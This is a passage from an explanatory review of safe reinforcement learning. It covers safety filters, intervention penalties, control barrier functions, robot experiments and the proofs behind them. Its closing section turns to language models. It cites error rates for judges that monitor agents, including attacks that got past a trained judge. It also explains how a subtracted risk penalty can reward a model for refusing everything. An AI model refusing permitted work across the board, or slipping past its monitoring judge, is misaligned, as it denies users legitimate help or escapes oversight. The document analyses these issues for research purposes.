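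Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers could omit the filter after enough training if computing time is critical, but they report no test of this policy without it. The drone and docking results make such a test essential. Removing the filter would also save only a modest amount of time for many uses, since the agent and filter together already ran 3.6 times faster on average than the conventional planner they replaced.

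## Policies trained to run without the filter

The drone and docking agents trained with penalties could do their tasks without the filter, but they still broke safety limits. Two other teams set out to train policies that would need no filter after training. In 2021, Nolan Wagener, Byron Boots and Ching-An Cheng proved a bound on how often such a policy commits safety violations. In October 2025, Lizhi Yang, Blake Werner, Massimiliano de Sa and Aaron Ames published a method, tested its filter and penalty separately, and then ran it on a humanoid robot. Together, these two studies are the strongest evidence that penalties can make a policy itself safer.

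### Intervening when an action adds risk

The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, called SAILR, needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, such as braking to a halt. It also needs an estimate, Q̄(s, a), of the risk of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy takes over from then on. The filter intervenes when

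Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, backup) > η

The left side is the risk that the action adds compared with handing over control immediately, and η is a threshold. Suppose a robot near a ledge has a 1 per cent risk of falling if it brakes now. Accelerating for one more step would raise the risk to 1.5 per cent, and a sharp turn to 30 per cent. With η at 0.08, the filter allows the acceleration and blocks the turn.

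If the robot is already sliding over the edge and braking can't save it, no action adds any risk, so SAILR's filter doesn't intervene. A filter based on total risk would block every action in that state, even though its backup policy couldn't help. SAILR's rule always allows the agent at least one action.

### Losing the rest of the episode

When the filter intervenes, the backup policy steers the robot to safety, but the agent's record of the episode ends with the action it proposed and a penalty for that action. The learning data excludes any reward the robot earns under the backup policy.

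An intervention therefore reduces the agent's return by much more than the penalty itself. If the agent usually receives a reward of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, it loses about 50 in discounted future reward. Unlike the docking agents, an agent trained with SAILR can't accept a small penalty in return for the filter's help, because it never benefits from being corrected.

The resulting problem has no constraints, so an ordinary algorithm can solve it. Wagener and colleagues used PPO.

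### A bound on violations without the filter

The proof compares the same policy with and without the filter. Take an unfiltered episode that ends in a violation. If the policy never proposed an action that the filter would have blocked, the same episode could have happened with the filter on. Otherwise, the policy proposed at least one such action. This gives

risk with filter off ≤ risk with filter on + probability of proposing a blocked action

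The probability p that the policy proposes a blocked action is small if the policy is close to optimal in the penalised problem. Let ε be the gap between its return and the best possible return, both including penalties. The policy loses p times the penalty on average, and it could have earned at least as much reward by choosing allowed actions instead. So p is at most ε divided by the penalty.

With a penalty of 1, the full theorem reads:

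risk with filter off ≤ Q̄(start, backup) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

Here σ allows for errors in Q̄ that understate the risk. If the backup policy has a risk of 0.001 from the start, σ and η are zero, and ε is 0.01, then the unfiltered policy has a risk of at most 0.011.

Wagener and colleagues also show that the learned policy's task return falls short of any other policy's by at most 2 / (1 − γ) times the other policy's probability of triggering the filter, plus ε. With γ at 0.99, a policy with a 1 per cent probability of triggering the filter could have a return up to 2 points plus ε higher than the learned policy's, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

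### The assumptions that matter most

The theorem assumes little about the environment. Violations must be final and earn no further reward, and the backup policy needs to be safe only from the starting state. Most of the difficulty is in learning a policy close enough to optimal. On the same 100-point scale, a policy that falls 1 per cent short of a maximum return of 100 has an ε of 1. The bound on the probability then exceeds 1, so it gives no protection. Keeping ε at 0.01 would require a policy within 0.01 per cent of that maximum.

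The threshold must also be small for the theorem to be informative, because the theorem divides it by 1 − γ. Most experiments used thresholds of 0.08 or 0.2 with γ = 0.99, which add 8 and 20 to the bound. A sharper inequality in the proof still gives about 0.89 and 0.95. Only the robot with a threshold of zero came close to the conditions under which the theorem is informative.

The theorem also discounts late violations. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen at step 500 counts as a risk of less than 0.01. A robot meant to run for hours would need a γ much closer to 1, which would make the other terms larger.

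Finally, the agent must always have an allowed action available. In an example from Wagener and colleagues, a path earns a reward of 1 and then leads to a state where the filter blocks every action. With a penalty of 1 and γ at 0.99, taking the path is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which beats an alternative worth 0. The optimal policy takes the path, and without the filter it commits a violation every time. A larger penalty would solve this case, but if the dead end came 500 steps after the reward, the penalty would have to exceed about 152. SAILR's rule avoids the problem as long as the backup policy uses only actions that the agent could choose.

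### Tests on a point robot and a half-cheetah

In the first experiment, Wagener and colleagues trained ten agents per method to control a simulated point robot. The robot earned reward for quickly following a circle with a radius of 5 but had to stay within 2.5 of the centre line, so it could not earn the full reward safely. SAILR had fewer violations during training than CPO or either of two Lagrangian methods, and its policies were also safer and earned more reward when tested without the filter.

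In the second experiment, the half-cheetah earned reward for speed while one of its links had to stay between 0.4 and 1 in height. Wagener and colleagues tested two filters here, with eight training runs each:

- A simple filter predicted the height after one step and ended the episode if it would leave a slightly narrower range.
- A planning filter looked 16 steps ahead and compared the proposed action with its own backup plan.

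The simple filter allowed no violations during training, but policies trained with it were consistently unsafe when run without it. Policies trained with the planning filter were consistently safe without it. Wagener and colleagues attribute the difference to whether allowed actions are available. A robot that is already toppling may have no action that keeps the link in range at the next step, so a warning one step ahead comes too late for the policy to learn anything useful from it. In a simulator, ending the episode at that moment also guarantees that no violations occur during training, but a real robot would keep falling.

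With the planning filter, any penalty above zero was enough to teach the agent to be safe, but the simple filter needed a relatively large one. With both filters, larger penalties made the unfiltered policy safer but lowered its return.

An inaccurate filter can pass its errors on to the policy. In some runs, the filter's model used half the point robot's true mass. At top speed, with maximum braking force along one axis, the robot stops in a distance of about 2, but the model predicts 1. When the cost applied only to actual violations, this error caused many violations in training and made the final policy less safe. A cost that started rising 0.5 before the boundary gave the filter some margin and made both problems much smaller.

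These experiments trained and tested agents in the same kind of environment. They are good evidence that an agent can stay safe without its filter among familiar hazards, but they did not test agents on new kinds of hazard.

### Control barrier functions

*CBF-RL* replaces the estimate of future risk with a control barrier function, h. This function is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter allows an action only if h doesn't fall too quickly:

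rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and h is its distance from the wall in metres. Approaching at speed v makes h fall at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α × h. With α at 1 per second, the robot's speed limit is 4 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away, and zero at the wall.

If the robot always drives at the limit and updates its speed every tenth of a second, it covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. The distance shrinks from 4 metres to 3.6, then 3.24, and never reaches zero. The steps have to be short, because a robot that held its initial speed for 1.5 seconds would travel 6 metres and hit the wall. Yang and colleagues prove that the continuous condition works almost exactly in a step-by-step simulation when the steps are short. Their proof covers a robot that can set its velocity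 directly. A robot with momentum needs a further condition because it can't slow down instantly.

The function h is a control barrier function only if every state has at least one action that satisfies the condition. This resembles SAILR's requirement that an allowed action always exists.

### Correcting and penalising each action

The filter projects unsafe velocities onto the boundary of the allowed set. With only one barrier condition, it can do this with a formula instead of a search:

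executed = proposed + (−α × h − g · proposed) × g / ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient of h, which points in the direction of h's fastest increase. The filter uses this formula only when the proposed velocity breaks the condition. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the wall and the proposed velocity is 2 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second along it. The correction reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.5 metres per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The formula takes so little compute that Yang and colleagues could run 4,096 simulations in parallel.

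The agent also receives an extra reward term, which is never positive:

min(g · proposed + α × h, 0) + exp(−‖proposed − executed‖² / σ²) − 1

In this formula, σ sets how quickly the exponential part responds to a correction. That part always lies between 0 and −1, which keeps very large corrections from dominating training, but it also becomes almost flat for large corrections. With σ at 0.5, overshooting the limit by 1.5 or by 3 brings nearly the same penalty, so this part alone would give a very unsafe agent little signal about which way to adjust.

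The other part has no lower limit. When h is a distance, this part equals minus the size of the correction, so it keeps favouring safer actions however unsafe the proposal is. It also penalises small corrections heavily. For a correction of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 under this part and about 0.04 under the exponential part, while the squared penalty in the drone study would be 0.01 at an α of 1.

In the navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiplied the whole term by 100. A correction of 0.1 then loses the agent about 14 points, while moving towards its goal at full speed earns it at most 20 points per step. A collision loses it only 1 point, so the agent has a much stronger incentive to satisfy the barrier condition than to avoid the collision penalty.

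### Filter, penalty or both

In the navigation task, a robot started at a random point in a two-dimensional world with random obstacles and a random goal. Yang and colleagues trained policies with the filter, the penalty, both or neither, and tested them in more than 1,000 random environments. An episode counted as a success if the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Success, filter off | Success, filter on |
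|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.4% | not tested |
| Filter only | 38.7% | 98.8% |
| Penalty only | 91.9% | not tested |
| Filter and penalty | 92.7% | 99.0% |

When the policies run without the filter, nearly all of the improvement comes from the penalty. Training with both the filter and the penalty raised success by 0.8 percentage points over the penalty alone, which is less than one standard error for 1,000 independent episodes per policy. Training with the filter alone was worse than training with no protection, as with the plain shield in Snake. The filter was still useful during training because it prevented violations and the agents learned faster.

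The Snake experiment left open whether agents fail without a shield because they never experienced a collision. Here, the agent trained with only the penalty could collide during training, while the filter protected the agent trained with both. The two did equally well without the filter, so in this task an agent didn't need to experience collisions if it received a frequent, graded penalty. The random layouts probably helped too, since they exposed the agent to many different approaches to an obstacle.

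Yang and colleagues then disturbed the robot's motion with random noise scaled to 20 per cent of its maximum speed. When run without the filter, the agent trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 91.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 87.6 per cent for the penalty-only agent. The 4.1-point gap is about three standard errors, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain it. But Yang and colleagues report one success rate per method and no spread across training runs, and other studies found large differences between runs.

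The policy had not fully learned the constraint. Switching the filter back on raised success from 92.7 to 99.0 per cent, which suggests that in about 63 of every 1,000 episodes, the unfiltered robot had a collision that the filter would have prevented. The test layouts came from the same random process as the training layouts, so the agent had learned to handle new arrangements of obstacles but not new kinds of danger.

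### A humanoid on stairs

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine without a filter. They left the filter out because it needs an accurate estimate of the robot's position, which is hard to get from noisy sensors, and because filters in general use computing time that a walking robot can't easily spare.

For obstacle avoidance, h was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, with both treated as cylinders. The robot slowed down or changed direction even when its operator commanded it to walk into the obstacle. For climbing stairs, h was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, the vertical face of a step. The robot could not see the stairs and had to infer their shape from the positions and movements of its joints.

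The robot climbed wooden stairs with risers of 14 centimetres and outdoor concrete stairs with risers of 14 and 15 centimetres. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where a robot running a policy trained without the barrier function caught its feet and stumbled. These tests differed from training more than the navigation tests did, because the policy moved from a simulator to a real robot and to stairs of varying roughness, but the hazard was the same as in training.

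The study doesn't report how many trials the robot ran or how often it fell, so the demonstrations can't establish a failure rate. A robot that falls on 25 per cent of its climbs, for example, would still get through about one in 18 sets of ten climbs without falling. The comparison on the high stairs also left out a policy trained with the penalty alone, so the filter's contribution there is unknown.

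Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, applied the same approach to a G1 carrying heavy loads. Their barrier function was based on the capture point, roughly where the robot would have to step to avoid falling. In simulation, adding the barrier function during training reduced a combined measure of imbalance by 35.7 per cent, and after training, the robot needed only its neural network. The comparison added the filter and the penalty together, so it is unclear which of them helped. *BarrierFormer* (2026) uses CBF-RL as a baseline but leaves the filter on during testing, so its results are not evidence about the policy alone.

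### Several robots without a filter

Gadipudi and colleagues tested CBF-RL in a harder setting in November 2026, with up to three robots moving among obstacles. The robots could sense only nearby objects. "Direct" robots set their velocity immediately, while "momentum" robots could only accelerate and brake. Each figure below comes from three training runs with 100 unfiltered episodes each.

| Robots and obstacles | Direct: episodes with a collision | Direct: robots reaching goal | Momentum: episodes with a collision | Momentum: robots reaching goal |
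|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 0.0% | 99.3% | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 5.7% | 37.7% | 22.7% | 99.3% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 4.7% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 11.4% |

For a single robot, the results support the original findings. With three robots, the robots collided often, failed to reach their goals, or both. When the momentum robots could observe the whole scene with four obstacles, they collided even more, in 67.3 per cent of episodes. One likely reason is that the filter coordinated all the robots during training, whereas without it each robot has to choose a safe velocity without knowing what the others are about to do. Gadipudi and colleagues were testing CBF-RL as a rival to their own method, and a team focused on CBF-RL might have found better settings.

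Their alternative trains the policy mainly by imitation. The policy learns from the safe actions that the filter executed and copies the filter's outputs in artificial states where a collision is close. The robots never have to enter those states, so training remains safe. With local sensing, the policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter across the settings in the table, and at least 93 per cent of robots reached their goals. If the episodes were independent, this result would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.17 per cent. When the robots could sense the whole scene, however, three robots among four obstacles still collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes.

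A policy trained with three robots also had no collisions in teams of up to eight. This tests generalisation more broadly than new obstacle positions do, though the type of danger was still the same: collision with a robot or an obstacle.

Gadipudi and colleagues prove a bound for robots that set their velocity directly. If the policy's approach speed never exceeds the barrier condition's limit by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν / α. If ν is 0.1 metres per second and α is 1 per second, the robot can go at most 10 centimetres past the boundary, however long it runs. A boundary drawn 15 centimetres outside the obstacle would therefore prevent any collision. However, it is hard to show that ν stays small in every state the policy visits. When they link training error to collision risk, they assume that the artificial states adequately cover the states that occur in use.

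### Why these policies did better alone

The successful designs heavily penalised reliance on the filter. SAILR ends the episode when the filter intervenes, and CBF-RL deducts a large part of a step's reward even for a small correction. The drone and docking agents that depended on their filters had received only a very small penalty for each correction.

The timing of the penalty also matters. CBF-RL's barrier condition tightens gradually as the robot approaches an obstacle, and SAILR's planning filter penalises the agent while safe alternatives remain. The simple half-cheetah filter acted only at the last possible step, and its policies failed without it. An early penalty is not enough for a policy to run without its filter, since the informed shield in Snake also penalised the agent early. That shield's penalty was constant, whereas CBF-RL's grows with the size of the error.

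The tasks were probably easier in one respect, because a robot can avoid a fixed obstacle by following a simple rule based on distance, while a snake has to predict an opponent. CBF-RL's weaker results with three robots suggest that this difference matters.

### A learned filter that stays on

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, also penalise corrections but keep the filter. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, is named after Dyna, an approach in which an agent learns a model of its environment and practises in it. Dyna-SAuR uses such a model to train both a policy and a filter. The filter avoids failures and states where the model's predictions are uncertain.

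The program reduces the reward by the distance between the proposed and executed actions and stores the proposed action in the learning tuple. It penalises some actions because the model is uncertain about them, not because they are known to be dangerous. As the agent gathers data, the model becomes reliable in more states and the filter permits more actions. The program then retrains the policy from scratch so that it doesn't keep behaviour learned under an earlier, stricter filter.

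Across ten training runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run while learning to balance a pole on a moving cart and drive the cart to a goal. On this task and a simulated walking robot, it reduced failures during learning by at least a factor of 100 compared with the other methods tested. These counts exclude failures during an initial period of data collection without safety constraints, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Eisele and colleagues ran the final policies with the filter on and did not report results without it.

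## The case for keeping the filter and dropping the penalty

A designer who plans to keep the filter after training has less reason to teach the policy what is unsafe. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, posted in October 2025, Donggeon David Oh, Duy Nguyen, Haimin Hu and Jaime Fernández Fisac prove that an agent behind an ideal filter can learn the best safe behaviour without any penalty. The agent can keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, as long as the same filter corrects them in training and in use. Oh and colleagues recommend building the filter once and then training any number of policies behind it.

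### The safety-critical problem and the filtered problem

Oh and colleagues start from a problem in which the agent must maximise expected return while keeping its probability of ever entering a failure state at zero. This is stricter than the limit on average cost in Lagrangian methods.

Let Ω* be the set of states from which the agent can guarantee that it never fails, like the winnable positions in the water-tank game. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to a state in Ω*.

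A filter F takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. It is "perfect" if it meets two conditions:

- F(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, then F(s, a) = a.

The second condition makes the filter as permissive as it can be without allowing unsafe actions. The definition does not specify which safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one, so it covers both replacement and projection.

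In the filtered problem, F is part of the environment. When the agent proposes a, the next state and reward come from the executed action F(s, a). The agent learns from the naive tuple, with no penalty.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has three parts:

1. Every training episode that starts in Ω* stays there, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that is certain to converge on ordinary problems with bounded, discounted rewards also converges on the filtered problem, under the same conditions on exploration and step sizes.
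3. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered problem, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem.

The first part follows directly from the first condition on the filter. The second holds because a fixed filter and a fixed environment together form another fixed environment, which is also how Alshiekh and colleagues argued for shields. The proof of the third part compares the best value of each state in the two problems:

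1. In the original problem, the best value V(s) is the maximum of r(s, a) + γ × (expected V(s′)) over all safe actions a.
2. In the filtered problem, it is the maximum of the same expression over all proposals, with F(s, a) in place of a.
3. The actions that F can return are exactly the safe ones. It never returns an unsafe action, and it returns any safe action that the agent proposes.
4. Both maximums are therefore over the same set of executed actions. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal in every state.
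5. A policy's return in the filtered problem is the return of its executed actions, so a near-optimal policy there gives a near-optimal safe policy in the original problem.

At the ledge, for example, even a policy that always proposes "step" is optimal in the filtered problem, because the filter makes it stop every time.

The theorem is not an argument against penalties, because adding one to a perfect filter leaves the best achievable return unchanged. A perfect filter passes every safe action, so the agent can earn the same return without incurring a penalty by proposing the executed actions itself. Among policies that would otherwise earn equal returns, the penalty favours those that propose safe actions. The objection to penalties has to come from practice, where policies explore at random and a large penalty can drive them away from the edge of the safe set, as it did in Markgraf and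 colleagues' navigation task.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proved that if a shield caps the probability of a violation and uses exact risks, the best policy under the shield is also the best policy that respects the cap. This proof predates the similar result that Oh and colleagues present as the first of its kind.

### What a cautious filter costs

Suppose an object moves along a line and must stay within 1 metre of the centre. At each step it loses reward equal to its distance from a target 2 metres from the centre. The best safe position is the edge of this range, where it loses 1 per step. A filter that stops the object at 0.8 metres is also safe, but the object then loses 1.2 per step. With γ at 0.99, the discounted loss from staying there is 120 instead of 100. More training can't recover the difference, because no proposed action can move the object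 past 0.8 metres. The third step of the proof fails because this filter can return only some of the safe actions.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *FAITH*, with an object that has to accelerate and brake. They trained PPO agents with different filters and no penalties. The best possible controller had a return of −219.4.

| Filter | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −219.4 | 100% |
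| Simplified, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Simplified, permissive setting | −187.5 | 0% |
| Learned | −220.6 | 100% |

The simplified filters set the object's permitted speed by its distance from the edge, without accounting for its limited braking. If the units are metres and seconds, an object half a metre from the edge can stop in time from at most 1 metre per second. At that distance, the cautious setting allowed 0.25 metres per second. The permissive setting allowed 1.5 metres per second, a speed at which the object needs more than a metre to stop.

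A little extra caution can also greatly reduce performance. If a robot has 20 centimetres of clearance on each side of a doorway, it can still get through with an unnecessary margin of 15 centimetres, but with a margin of 25 it has to take another route or give up.

If designers accept a small risk instead of none, there may be no single most permissive filter. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and an agent meets two opportunities in turn, each with an 8 per cent risk. Taking both brings the total risk to about 15 per cent, so the filter can allow either one but not both. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore aims for shields that could not permit more without losing their guarantee, and notes that a problem generally has many of them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield avoids this choice because its risk budget lets the agent decide which risks to take.

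### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their approach with a simulated car on two tasks. In "Goal", the car had to reach a target without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In "Circle", it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. They trained SAC agents behind two filters, both of which used a learned emergency policy:

- The value-based filter overrode an action if a learned estimate of safety was too low.
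- The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the emergency policy. It allowed the action only if the car could come safely to a stop.

The comparison agents had no filter. One group used CPO, and the other used SAC with episodes that ended at the first violation. Ending the episode works like a penalty because the agent loses all later reward, but no group had an explicit penalty.

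Over five training runs per method, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. In Goal, both filtered groups matched the return of unfiltered SAC, while CPO took much longer to reach it. In Circle, the agents trained with the rollout-based filter learned faster than all the others and reached a higher return.

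The theorem doesn't predict that higher return. A filter can preserve the best safe return but can't raise it, so the other agents must have earned less than they could have. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty, because no agent trained with both a filter and an intervention penalty.

### Robots that compete

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to contests, where a robot's safety and success also depend on its opponent. Three of the four researchers behind the original theorem also worked on this paper.

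Their theorem concerns Nash equilibria, pairs of policies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. If two policies are in equilibrium when perfect filters are on, the filtered policies are in equilibrium among all safe policies. If one player had a better safe policy, the filter would pass that policy's actions unchanged, so the player could switch to it in the filtered game, and the original pair would not be in equilibrium. The theorem does not cover opponents that are willing to act unsafely.

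In the experiments, two four-legged robots raced to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In the first stage of their method, S2C, Wu and colleagues trained an emergency policy against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail, and trained a network to estimate the safety of each action. In the second stage, they trained the playing policies against current and earlier opponents with the resulting filter on, without penalising interventions.

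The experiments compared S2C with four methods that trained without a filter, testing each of the four alone and with S2C's filter added after training. All nine versions played in a tournament, and the table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training | Wins, filter off | Episodes without a violation, filter off | Wins, filter on | Episodes without a violation, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
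| S2C | not tested | not tested | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Violation penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Episode ends at violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter afterwards made the penalised agents about as safe as the S2C agents but hardly changed how often they won. In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, the filter reduced the penalised agents' wins from 51 to 42 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain that these agents kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter kept interrupting them.

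S2C was also harder to beat. Its strongest opponent in the tournament won 11 percentage points more games than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other methods. Some of these opponents played without a filter, a case the theorem doesn't cover. But none had trained specifically to beat S2C, and an opponent that had might do better.

A real robot trained with S2C succeeded against a human in seven out of ten trials as attacker and seven out of ten as defender. The robot trained with a violation penalty succeeded in three as attacker and four as defender. The penalty-trained robot had no filter, so these trials don't show how much of S2C's advantage came from its training and how much from the filter.

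The study includes the explicit penalty that the car experiments lacked, but it is unclear how strong a baseline this was. Wu and colleagues tried several settings for CPO and the Lagrangian method but don't mention doing the same for the penalty. They also didn't train an agent with both the filter and an intervention penalty.

During training, feints and sudden turns appeared earlier with S2C. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which brakes or steadies the robot when it gets into danger. A policy that learns such moves with the filter may be unable to perform them without it.

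### Adding penalties when the filter stays on

Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*. They took TWIST2 and SONIC, two existing policies that make a humanoid robot follow a reference motion, and trained them further in scenes with obstacles. Every test used a filter based on control barrier functions. Some versions received penalties when the filter corrected their actions and when they proposed actions that broke the barrier condition. Some received information about the nearest constraint, including which changes to the action would move the robot away from it. The results below are for TWIST2 in simulation.

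| Further training | Time in violation | Tracking error | Change in commands per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.8% | 4.1 cm | 0.212 |
| Filter only | 19.3% | 3.8 cm | 0.259 |
| Filter and penalties | 15.5% | 5.5 cm | 0.180 |
| Filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 3.5 cm | 0.197 |
| Filter, penalties and information | 1.7% | 4.3 cm | 0.174 |

Penalties reduced violations even with the filter always on, but the robot followed its reference less closely. With SONIC, the ranking for violations was the same but the differences were smaller, ranging from 14.2 per cent with only the filter to 11.3 per cent with all the components combined.

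These results are consistent with the theorem because two of its assumptions fail here. The filter was imperfect and relaxed its limits when it couldn't satisfy all of them, so a more dangerous proposal could lead to a worse violation. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state, but the original policies couldn't see the obstacles. Whether a ball is just to the left or just to the right of the hand's path, such a policy receives the same input until the filter first intervenes, so it can't learn which way to move. An agent may therefore do without penalties or a model of the filter, but it still has to observe what the filter reacts to.

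The table also bears on the objection that repeated correction makes movement jerky. Oh and colleagues associate this chattering with policies that are unaware of the filter, and tests on the real robot gave some support for that view. When TWIST2 was trained without the filter, operators had to stop five of ten trials because the robot thrashed violently. They stopped none when training included the filter, penalties and information. In simulation, however, training with the filter alone made TWIST2's commands less steady than training without it, while penalties made them steadier.

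### How quickly the agent learns

The theorem covers the best policy that training could reach but not how long training takes to reach it. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. In their tests, the rollout-based filter sped up learning in Circle, where driving faster brings the car closer to the wall, but made less difference in Goal, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles.

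The choice of substitute action doesn't affect the best achievable return, but it can considerably affect how fast the agent learns. For example, a filter that stops a car whenever the agent proposes an unsafe action can meet the definition of a perfect filter, but an untrained agent might then spend most of its time stopped.

An agent may also never reach the optimum. The second part of the theorem preserves only the guarantees an algorithm already has, and practical training with neural networks often has none. A penalty can therefore help the agent find a policy, as it did in Kushwaha and Biron's stalled training runs, even though the theorem shows that the policy exists without a penalty.

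### Where an adequate filter is hard to build

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the standard exact method for computing the largest safe set doesn't scale beyond about six continuous state variables. For more complex systems, they propose learning an approximate filter. *Gameplay Filters* (2024), from the same research group, describes one for a walking robot with 36-dimensional dynamics. Before allowing an action, the filter simulates a contest between an emergency policy and an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It worked on two real four-legged robots, even when people tugged at them.

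But a learned filter loses the guarantee. The S2C agents still committed a violation in about one in ten episodes, and Wu and colleagues leave open how much small errors in the filter weaken their theorem. Zhang and colleagues likewise apply the single-agent theorem only to a perfect version of their filter.

Even a well-designed filter depends on the rest of the system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by AI, lists three things it needs: up-to-date estimates of the state, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's calculation fails. For a team of robots, a central filter also needs every robot's position and proposed action. With 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 milliseconds per filter calculation, a third of the time available for each step. Their filter-free policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

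### When the filter fails in use

The theorem assumes that the filter runs at every step. If it stops, the policy may be unable to stay safe, as the drones trained with small penalties were. Suppose a robot's filter fails near a hazard once in 1,000 hours, and the policy always crashes without it. If training with penalties enabled the policy to avoid 95 per cent of those crashes, it would crash only once in 20,000 hours.

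This protection is much weaker when the filter is running but wrong about a hazard, because the intervention penalty then misses the hazard too, as in Road Runner. An independent emergency stop could cover some of those cases, provided it used different sensors or a different model.

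## Penalties in the training of language models

All the filters described so far depended on a model of the environment or on a narrow hazard that a classifier could learn to recognise. Neither is available for most of what a language model does. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, its action may be a whole answer or a tool call, which is a structured command that runs a program or books a train, for example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between proposed and executed tool calls, as with other actions, and advises having a filter or a human check the proposed call before it is executed when the tool is risky.

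The water tank's shield had to cover 602 positions, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. The main obstacle, however, is predicting harm. Whether a paragraph about household chemicals is dangerous depends on who reads it and what they do next, which no available model predicts. Designers therefore have a judge, usually another language model, score the output, and they penalise whatever it detects.

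Judges can miss harmful actions and block harmless ones. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a judge that checked a web agent's actions blocked 72 per cent of those that broke the rules. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), 8.2 per cent of attacks on an agent succeeded despite a trained judge, which also blocked 7.5 per cent of harmless episodes. If a judge with similar error rates assigned penalties during training, and one episode in 100 was harmful, it would penalise about 92 harmful episodes and 742 harmless ones in every 10,000. Nearly nine in ten penalties would therefore discourage acceptable behaviour.

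*StepGuard* (2026) found that existing judges range from far too strict to far too lenient. To correct this, it trains a judge with more weight on whichever class the judge currently gets wrong more often. The weight adjusts automatically, as in the Lagrangian method.

### SafeCap: usefulness discounted by risk

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*, published in August, used a judge to make models safer at answering questions about images. An image can carry a harmful request past a model's training, for example as text inside the picture. They therefore trained the model to describe the image in a caption before answering. A judge model then gives the answer a usefulness score u and a risk score h, both from 0 to 5, and the reward for the answer is

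u × γ^h

with γ set to 0.35. Each extra point of risk removes 65 per cent of the reward. The table compares this discount with an ordinary subtracted penalty of 2 per point of risk.

| Answer | u | h | u − 2h | u × 0.35^h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and safe | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Helpful, slightly risky | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Helpful, quite risky | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0.21 |
| Refusal with some safe information | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
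| Empty refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the subtraction, an empty refusal scores higher than a quite risky answer, so a model that often misjudges risk can gain by refusing everything. Ma and colleagues chose the discount to avoid this. With the discount, an informative refusal still scores higher than the risky answer, but an empty refusal never scores higher than an answer with any usefulness.

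The discount may have its own weakness. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples eight responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, with each score's distance from the average divided by the spread of scores. If seven responses were empty refusals worth 0 and the eighth was helpful but had the maximum risk, the eighth would score only 0.026. That would still be more than two standard deviations above the average, so this part of the reward would reinforce it. The method therefore relies on the judge giving a sensible refusal some credit for usefulness.

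A second reward depends on the caption. A text-only model answers the same question from the caption alone. The caption earns reward for detail only if a judge finds that both models' answers treat the situation as equally safe or unsafe.

The next table gives average scores on five safety benchmarks and six benchmarks of visual ability, where higher is better. "Base" models have not yet learned to follow instructions.

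| Model | Safety, untrained, no caption | Safety, untrained, with caption | Safety, trained, with caption | Visual ability, untrained, with caption | Visual ability, trained, with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 51.22 | 41.99 | 45.98 | 45.59 | 51.96 |
| 2B-Base | 35.04 | 41.72 | 45.40 | 38.98 | 46.12 |
| 4B | 57.00 | 50.43 | 57.06 | 51.98 | 56.49 |
| 4B-Base | 38.31 | 40.43 | 59.39 | 53.13 | 53.05 |

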